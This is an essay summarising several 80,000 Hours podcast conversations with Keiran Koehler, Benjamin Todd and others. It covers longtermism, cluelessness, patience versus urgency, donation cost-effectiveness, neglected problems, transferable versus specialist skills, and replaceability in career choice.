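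All four groups assume that people can deliberately make the far future better. Koehler and Wiblin asked Greaves about that assumption when they interviewed her in October. One worry is that we are clueless about the consequences of what we do. MacAskill had given Wiblin the example of driving to the cinema, which slightly delays other drivers, changes when some of them conceive children, and eventually changes who exists. We have no reason to expect those effects to be good rather than bad, so we can ignore them. The harder cases are those where we have reasons to expect both good and bad effects and can't weigh them against each other. Greaves doesn't think that cluelessness defeats longtermism, and she answers the objection at length in *The case for strong longtermism*, which she wrote with MacAskill (2021). She also discussed whether to bet on a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. Ord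 can mostly avoid that question, since a one in six chance of catastrophe isn't tiny.

### Waiting or acting

Koehler found the broad urgent position confusing. Todd had said that a moment is influential only if people know what to do about it, so those who don't know should apparently wait rather than think it urgent to act. Todd replied that the stakes and the chance of making a difference might be high enough to outweigh the missing knowledge, though he agreed that ignorance is a reason for patience. Koehler offered another answer, that people could keep watch and recognise the important moment when it came, but Todd said this sounded more like patient longtermism. Todd's better answer was probably his example of great-power war, because preventing such a war would help with many dangers at once, even if people don't know which is the worst.

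Koehler also doubted that the dispute mattered much for careers. Patient and urgent longtermists disagree about the importance of the coming centuries, but someone choosing a job wants to know about the next couple of decades. Todd admitted that the difference was "maybe a bit less than it might first seem". Some urgent longtermists do think that the next ten or twenty years are especially important, and they should be a little less willing to spend time on career capital. That could persuade someone already unsure about a PhD not to do one. Koehler suggested that someone who expected the crucial moment around the end of the century would count as urgent but might give the same career advice as a patient longtermist, and Todd agreed.

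He illustrated this with money, using a model by the researcher Phil Trammell:

| When the most influential period is | Share of resources to spend each year |
|---|---|
| No special time soon (patient) | about a percentage point less than for the next 100 years |
| The next 100 years | a couple of percent |
| The next 10 years | nearer 10% |

Ignoring investment returns, a fund that spends 2% of its money each year still has about 82% of it after a decade, while one that spends 10% has about 35%. These figures support Koehler's objection. Believing that this is a pivotal century hardly changes the plan, which changes a lot only if the pivotal moment is a few years away. Koehler also checked what counts as spending. Todd treats building a movement as an investment, so a donor could give away half their money in a year and still count as patient if most of it went to recruiting people.

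Finally, Koehler challenged Todd on what to do when you can't decide between the two views. Todd had suggested that patience keeps more options open, but Koehler's intuition was that waiting "seems like a bigger mistake" if it turns out that you should have acted. Todd partly agreed, saying that failing to prevent an extinction would be "the ultimate loss of optionality", but he was unsure whether uncertainty was a reason to act or to wait.

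He then mentioned an argument by the economist Martin Weitzman, and Koehler said she didn't follow its last step. A discount rate is the rate at which we count benefits for less the later they come. Weitzman showed that if you are unsure which rate is right, you should use lower and lower rates for more distant times. An example that Ord and Wiblin had discussed in March illustrates this. Suppose humanity's chance of dying out is 50% per century, 2% per century or one in a million per century, and you think each is equally likely. The chance that humanity survives 100 centuries is practically zero in the first case, about 13% in the second and almost 100% in the third. The average is about 38%, and nearly all of it comes from the safest case, whose share grows the further ahead you look.

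Todd took this as a reason for patience, because a low discount rate makes resources more valuable later. But Wiblin had used the same reasoning to argue for reducing existential risk *now*, since a long, safe future is worth a great deal if we survive to reach it. Todd's argument also doesn't answer Koehler's objection, because saved money is useful later only if there are still people to spend it.

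She also asked what a listener convinced by patient longtermism should do. Todd suggested movement building, research into global priorities, or "earning to save", which means taking a well-paid job and investing the money to give away later. He thought 80,000 Hours might neglect this perspective a little. But the community was already saving a lot, because many of its members were young and building skills, and its largest funder was holding on to most of its money.

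### AI in Koehler's interviews and at 80,000 Hours since

Koehler never gave her own probability of an AI catastrophe in these conversations. With Ord, she mostly tested his reasoning. When he described a system that only answers questions, she asked whether it would lack any wish to take control, and he said that it might not want anything at all. With Todd, she asked whether good handling of AI could make the difference between "an okay future and an awesome future", restating his fourth kind of longtermism. Later in that chat, she said that 80,000 Hours was uncertain about how likely AI is to be a big existential risk, among other things. She was speaking for the organisation, but the remark suggests that she also regarded the question as open. Koehler and colleagues included an interview with Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who had scrutinised the classic arguments for AI risk, in the chat's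 list of related episodes.

80,000 Hours has since become much more definite. The social media title of its page *How to use your career to reduce AI risk*, last updated in September 2026, is "AGI poses extreme risks". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The site's menu now has a separate heading for AI careers. Under "core problems", it lists loss of control first and extreme concentration of power second, ahead of engineered pandemics, great-power conflict, factory farming, global health and climate change. The menu's order isn't necessarily a strict ranking, but the podcast has also shifted towards AI. By July 2026, 80,000 Hours had filed 90 episodes, about a third of the total, under AI and 13 under climate change.

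## Choosing a problem and a career

### Todd's argument for effective altruism

A person can care about the common good and still see no point in searching for the best way to serve it. Todd tried to show why they should search in the chat that Koehler and colleagues published on 21 September 2020. He found it "a bit alarming" that nobody seemed to have written out a rigorous argument for effective altruism, so he offered one with three premises:

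1. Actions differ greatly in how much they contribute to the common good.
2. People can find the unusually good ones with moderate effort.
3. Those actions are different from what common sense would have people do anyway.

If these premises are true, someone who cares about the common good makes a mistake by settling for a typical way of helping, and the mistake is bigger the more strongly the premises hold.

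Koehler asked what would follow if each premise were false. If the best action were only 1.005 times as good as the others, it would hardly matter which one you chose. If you were bankrupt by the time you had found it, the search wouldn't have been worth it. And if people already did the best things, nobody would need a movement to tell them to, because "we'll do it on accident anyway". She thought any one of these would defeat the argument. Todd agreed, but said hardly anyone flatly denies a premise. He thought a realistic sceptic would be "a bit unenthused about all three together".

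Mild doubts add up, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the best option does 100 units of good, an ordinary one does 1, and you are sure to find the best. Searching then makes you 100 times as effective. Now suppose the best does 10, the ordinary one does 4, and you have an even chance of finding the best and otherwise fall back on the ordinary one. You can then expect to do 7 units, only 1.75 times as much as without searching. Todd would still care about a difference of that size, since he said that saving two people instead of one is a huge deal.

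### How many lives a donor can save

Todd thought a convincing example was the best support for the premises, because a good one supports all three at once. His example was an American graduate who earns $70,000 to $80,000 a year and gives away about a tenth, or $8,000. He estimated that charities recommended by GiveWell, which researches where donations do the most good, can save "a life equivalent" for roughly $1,500. Over a forty-year career, that comes to about 213 ($8,000 × 40 ÷ $1,500), which Todd rounded to 200. Koehler said that if you saved 200 people in a single event, you would think "I'm a hero".

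According to an editor's note in the transcript, a life equivalent isn't the same as a life. GiveWell (2017) also tries to count the ways a programme improves lives or raises incomes, so a figure in life equivalents can include benefits to people who would have survived without the programme. The note puts the cost of saving a life through Malaria Consortium at $3,400, which more than halves Todd's total. GiveWell (2021) has since raised the figure. Its November 2025 update puts the average cost for its four top charities at between $3,500 and $5,500, based on grants from 2022 to 2024.

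| Cost used | Result of giving $8,000 a year for 40 years |
|---|---|
| $1,500 per life equivalent (Todd, 2020) | about 213 life equivalents |
| $3,400 per life, Malaria Consortium (editor's note, 2020) | about 94 lives |
| $4,000 per life, Malaria Consortium (2022–2024) | 80 lives |
| $5,500 per life, Against Malaria Foundation (2022–2024) | about 58 lives |

Saving even 58 lives is a great deal of good for someone with an ordinary job to do. But the calculation compares giving the money with keeping it, while Todd is addressing people who already want to help. A donor who would otherwise have given $8,000 to another charity needs to know how many lives that charity would have saved, which Todd didn't calculate.

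His example about meat fits the argument better. Like the woman Koehler had met in Berkeley, he compared chicken with beef, citing an estimate that a pound of chicken or fish causes roughly a thousand times as much animal suffering as a pound of beef. Koehler suggested comparing someone who knows this with someone who wants to reduce suffering but picks a meat to give up more or less at random. Todd said most people do worse than random, because they give up red meat first and keep eating fish. If the estimate is right, people trying to help could do far better with very little research.

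### Neglected problems

Most of 80,000 Hours' advice is about whole problems, and for these Todd relied heavily on neglectedness. The first people to work on a problem usually take the best opportunities, so later money does less good. GiveWell illustrates this with an imaginary charity budget for malaria nets. The first $1 million goes to the worst-affected areas and saves 200 lives at $5,000 each. The next $2 million goes to areas with less malaria and saves 250 lives at $8,000 each.

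Todd first compared American schools, which get about $1 trillion a year, with international aid, which he put at about $140 billion. He added that aid has to serve a billion people, while the schools serve a few tens of millions. Koehler pointed out that poor countries also spend their own money, and that the number of people affected belongs under importance, not neglectedness. Todd accepted both points and gave a clearer example. In 2020 the world was spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on climate change and less than $100 million on research into AI safety and long-term AI policy, at least a thousandfold difference.

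If AI safety and climate change were equally important and equally easy to make progress on, and if the value of an extra dollar fell in proportion to the money already going to each, an extra dollar would do at least a thousand times as much good in AI safety. Those are big assumptions, and Todd didn't fully rely on them. Later in the interview, he guessed that the most neglected problems might be ten times as pressing as climate change. Both spending figures date from 2020, so they don't show how neglected AI safety is now.

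Nobody can run a randomised trial on preventing an AI catastrophe, so the second premise is harder to defend for this problem than for malaria. Todd said the movement had shifted much of its money to a "hits-based" approach, in which funders, like start-up investors, back many uncertain projects and expect a few to do most of the good. Koehler clarified that this didn't mean supporting projects that might do serious harm. She also defended the older emphasis on evidence. She thought the movement was distinctive for constantly asking whether some other use of the money would do more good, and that people who keep asking this will look hard for evidence. Todd worried that the word "evidence" makes people think only of trials and measurements. Koehler suggested "best justified", which would also cover philosophical arguments.

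### Reasons to stay closer to common sense

Todd then went through considerations that make the best option look more like what people would have done anyway. The first was deference to other people. The average prediction of about a hundred good forecasters usually beats any individual's, so if equally sensible people disagree with you about AI safety, you have little reason to trust your own view over theirs. Koehler noted that this argument counts against the third premise, since it suggests that the right priorities are already common wisdom. Todd replied that deferring might still mean changing jobs, because many people would name climate change as the world's biggest problem but few of them work on it. He also thought the strong version of the argument was absurd, because it would mean that nobody could ever discover a new priority. That objection doesn't apply to a weaker version.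 Todd guessed that a group of experts would want some effort on AI safety, which is much less than making it the top priority.

Regression to the mean is a more technical worry. If your calculation makes one problem look 100 times as good to work on as the others, it probably contains errors in that problem's favour. How far to correct depends on how reliable the calculation is. If, for example, problems vary by large factors and your errors vary just as widely, the correction halves the difference on a logarithmic scale, and the estimate of 100 becomes about 10. The correction is larger for speculative estimates, so Todd said it might lead people back to something well tested like malaria nets, or even to helping friends move house.

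Motivation matters too, and people rarely have a passion for a problem they have never heard of. Koehler added that they won't have relevant experience either, and suggested that funders may refuse to pay for work on a problem that nobody takes seriously. But she said this confused her, because Todd had argued that crowded problems leave only poor opportunities, and now neglected problems seemed to have poor opportunities as well. Todd explained that an extra dollar may go further on a neglected problem, while on a popular one a scientist can win bigger grants or a campaigner can lead more people. He therefore expected a "sweet spot of neglectedness", where a problem is obscure enough to give you an advantage but familiar enough that you can get something done.

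Koehler's intuition was different. Even if literally nobody else were working on a problem, she said, "you'd probably still make a really big difference". She imagined that the first person to write about climate change was ignored for a lifetime, but that their one paper gave somebody a start thirty years later. Todd partly agreed, since the first person also finds out whether the problem deserves more work, and he conceded that the most neglected problems might be the best ones to work on. Her example is persuasive because we know that climate change was a real problem. Someone choosing an obscure problem today doesn't know whether it is real, and most papers on such problems probably go almost unread.

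She also raised an argument she associated with the economist Tyler Cowen, that economic growth does the most good and people already contribute to it by earning a living. If so, the third premise is false. Todd liked this style of objection but thought existential risks were more pressing than growth. According to an editor's note, Cowen may agree. Todd also doubted that ordinary work is the best way to raise the growth *rate*, which depends on innovation. Someone convinced by Cowen might have to fund scientists or invest in start-ups, which few people do.

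Koehler and Todd worried less about the idea that doing good is an efficient market, in which somebody would already have taken any exceptional opportunity. Koehler knew almost nobody who believed this, except perhaps her father, who had read Singer's essay on famine and replied that every attempt to help would have crazy side effects. Todd explained how the idea could be partly true. If a few opportunities are vastly better than the rest, a few rich donors can fund them all, and everyone else has to choose among roughly equal options. He thought Bill Gates and various governments had done this with the easiest childhood vaccinations. Koehler noted that someone could then accept the first two premises and still find no exceptional opportunity. She suggested that this person might look in another area, and Todd expected good opportunities to remain wherever the people who would benefit live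 abroad or haven't been born.

### Which skills to build

After choosing a problem, people still have to decide how much to commit to it. In the second half of the chat that Koehler and colleagues released on 1 September 2020, Todd named this as something 80,000 Hours might be getting wrong. Transferable career capital, such as management experience, is useful on many more paths than specialist career capital, such as machine-learning skills for AI safety.

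Todd imagined looking back in twenty years and finding either that today's priorities are still the right ones or that a new and more pressing problem, which he called "cause X", has appeared. He admitted that his explanation was hard to follow, and Koehler reduced it to two questions: how useful is the specialist's training if the priorities change, and how useful is the generalist's if they don't? Suppose the specialist does 10 units of good if the priorities stay the same and 2 if they change, while the generalist does 5 either way. The specialist does more good on average if the chance of no change is above three in eight. If the specialist's machine-learning skills did 4 units of good on the new problem instead of 2, that chance would only need to be above one in six.

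Todd remained unsure whether to favour transferable or specialist skills. He said that someone who needs both should start with transferable skills, because they can still specialise later. But a movement with 10,000 experts in different fields seemed more useful to him than one with 10,000 management consultants. Koehler observed that 80,000 Hours' advice leaned towards specialists and that this might be a mistake. Todd thought it could say more about transferable skills, though he didn't mainly mean consulting. He had also made that point in *#71*, an interview without Koehler that Wiblin, Harris and Todd (2020) published in March. He was more excited about civil servants and journalists, who can move from one problem to another.

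Todd also worried that readers might pick a career from 80,000 Hours' lists and do fairly well at it when they could have been outstanding at something else. His example was a person who struggles through economics, which the organisation slightly favoured, but would have been brilliant at psychology. Koehler said it depended on how much better they would be at psychology, and asked why the organisation couldn't stress personal fit more. Todd said it tried to, but readers remember a concrete list better than general advice to think about themselves.

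Koehler wondered whether stressing the world's needs more than is strictly justified might be "a good corrective", since people have heard since they were about eleven that they should choose a career by asking what they are good at. Todd mostly agreed but worried about devoted readers who hear the message too often. "Hopefully the typical reader isn't into us very much," Koehler said. Her defence works for newcomers, but devoted readers are the most likely to build a career around the advice.

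Todd recommended judging personal fit by finding out what a job involves from day to day. He had gone through two weeks of his own calendar and marked which activities gave him energy. Koehler preferred trying the work, or at least talking to somebody who does it. She had just listened to Douglas Hubbard's *How to Measure Anything* and was encouraged by the idea that the less you know, the more you can learn from half an hour's conversation.

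They also asked what they would recommend if longtermism were wrong. Todd thought he might adopt the outlook of a conventional economist, who counts effects over centuries but discounts them heavily, and he could imagine still prioritising climate change, pandemics or AI. Koehler took this as a sign that some of the advice was robust. The organisation has since turned towards AI, which has narrowed its advice. Someone following that advice is now more likely to specialise in one field, which makes Todd's worry about psychologists more serious.

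### What the movement was short of

The last of the chats, *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020), is about which extra resources would do the most good. Todd described three stages. Around 2012 the movement needed money. 80,000 Hours paid its staff about £15,000 a year, and another $100,000 would have covered four salaries. Around 2016 Open Philanthropy, a foundation with billions of dollars, began giving on a large scale, and the movement was short of talented people instead. By 2020 it had many talented people but lacked particular skills, such as AI safety research, and managers who could train newcomers. He guessed that the next shortage might be coordination.

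Todd told Koehler that even a rich company like DeepMind couldn't just pay to recruit or train the safety researchers it needed, because good safety researchers have to care whether their work makes AI safer, and money can't quickly produce people who do. She suggested that with enough time it might, and he agreed that shortages of this kind matter most when the work is urgent. Raising salaries helps less than an employer might hope, partly because the people who care most about doing good tend to care least about pay. An organisation that offers a newcomer three times the usual salary may also have to raise everybody else's. Koehler noted that a shortage of people can look like a shortage of money, because a foundation without enough staff to assess projects will leave good ones unfunded.

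Fixed salaries also make the most productive people especially valuable. If one researcher writes several times as many good papers as another for the same pay, the laboratory gets the extra papers free. Todd assumed that people differ this much. His evidence of a shortage was a survey in which organisations valued their latest hires at hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, more than most of those people could have donated. Koehler pointed out that an employer who has just paid for a long search won't want to repeat it. Todd agreed that this could explain a significant part of the figure.

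Open Philanthropy's recruitment was harder to interpret. More than a hundred applicants had strong résumés, but the foundation gave trials to only twelve and hired five. Koehler thought that hiring so few people despite having money available suggested large differences between the candidates. Todd acknowledged that the foundation might also have lacked the staff to train more of them.

### Would someone else do the job anyway?

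Replaceability was one of the first ideas Koehler associated with effective altruism. As she had heard the argument, if you turn down a job at a charity, someone else will do similar work, but if you turn down a well-paid job, the next person will probably keep the salary you would have given away. So you should take the well-paid job and donate, which the movement calls earning to give. Todd still counted replaceability as a point in favour of earning to give, but he rejected the extreme view that charity workers achieve nothing because they are all replaceable.

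Todd measures replaceability by dividing the difference you really make by the difference you seem to make. If a doctor performs 100 operations that save 100 lives, but only 10 more people survive than if the doctor had chosen another career, the factor is 10%. Koehler remarked that the scale is upside down, because the most replaceable people get the lowest number. Todd expected the factor to be low for British doctors because there are already about 100,000, and they presumably treat the patients who most need care. He also argued on economist Russ Roberts's podcast, EconTalk, that doctors have less impact than people may think. Koehler said 2020 was a strange year to make this argument, and Todd took the pandemic as a reminder that the answer depends on the details.

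The calculation for a charity job has to include the runner-up, who may be worse at the job and may do something useful instead. Suppose you would do 10 units of good in the job and the runner-up would do 6:

| | You take the job | You leave it to the runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Good done in the job | 10 | 6 |
| Good the runner-up does elsewhere | 3 | 0 |
| Total, before counting what you do elsewhere | 13 | 6 |

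Taking the job adds 7 units, so your factor is 70%, and it is worth taking unless you could add more than 7 elsewhere. Koehler raised the case where every other good job is full. The runner-up then has no useful job to move to, and your contribution falls to 4. She thought the movement's shortage of managers made this a real possibility. Todd agreed, but said the runner-up could still earn money and donate some of it.

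Koehler also asked about people who justify taking a harmful job in finance by saying that somebody else would do it anyway. Todd said that being replaceable might halve the harm you cause, but that this is no excuse if the harm is large. Koehler added that "you might be better at causing harm than the next person."

Todd advised spending little time on any of this. Replaceability might halve your impact, but your uncertainty about how much good the organisation does is usually much larger than that, and it is hard to tell even whether to adjust your estimate up or down. He would rather people thought about the problem, the employer and their personal fit. Personal fit already partly accounts for replaceability, because someone who is unusually good at a job is harder to replace.

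Koehler worried that listeners without rare skills would find the conversation demoralising. Michelle Hutchinson, 80,000 Hours' head of advising, had already discussed job searches with her and Wiblin on the podcast, and stressed how often people underestimate themselves. Todd likewise told people to apply for jobs they doubted they could get, and to have a real backup plan. Employers typically accept 1% to 10% of applicants, so most people will have to apply many times, even in a field that badly needs staff. About 76% of the movement's most engaged members wanted to work at one of its nonprofits, which didn't have enough jobs for them all. Koehler thought the movement should create more of those jobs and also support people who go into governments and universities, where they may have no colleagues who share their concerns.
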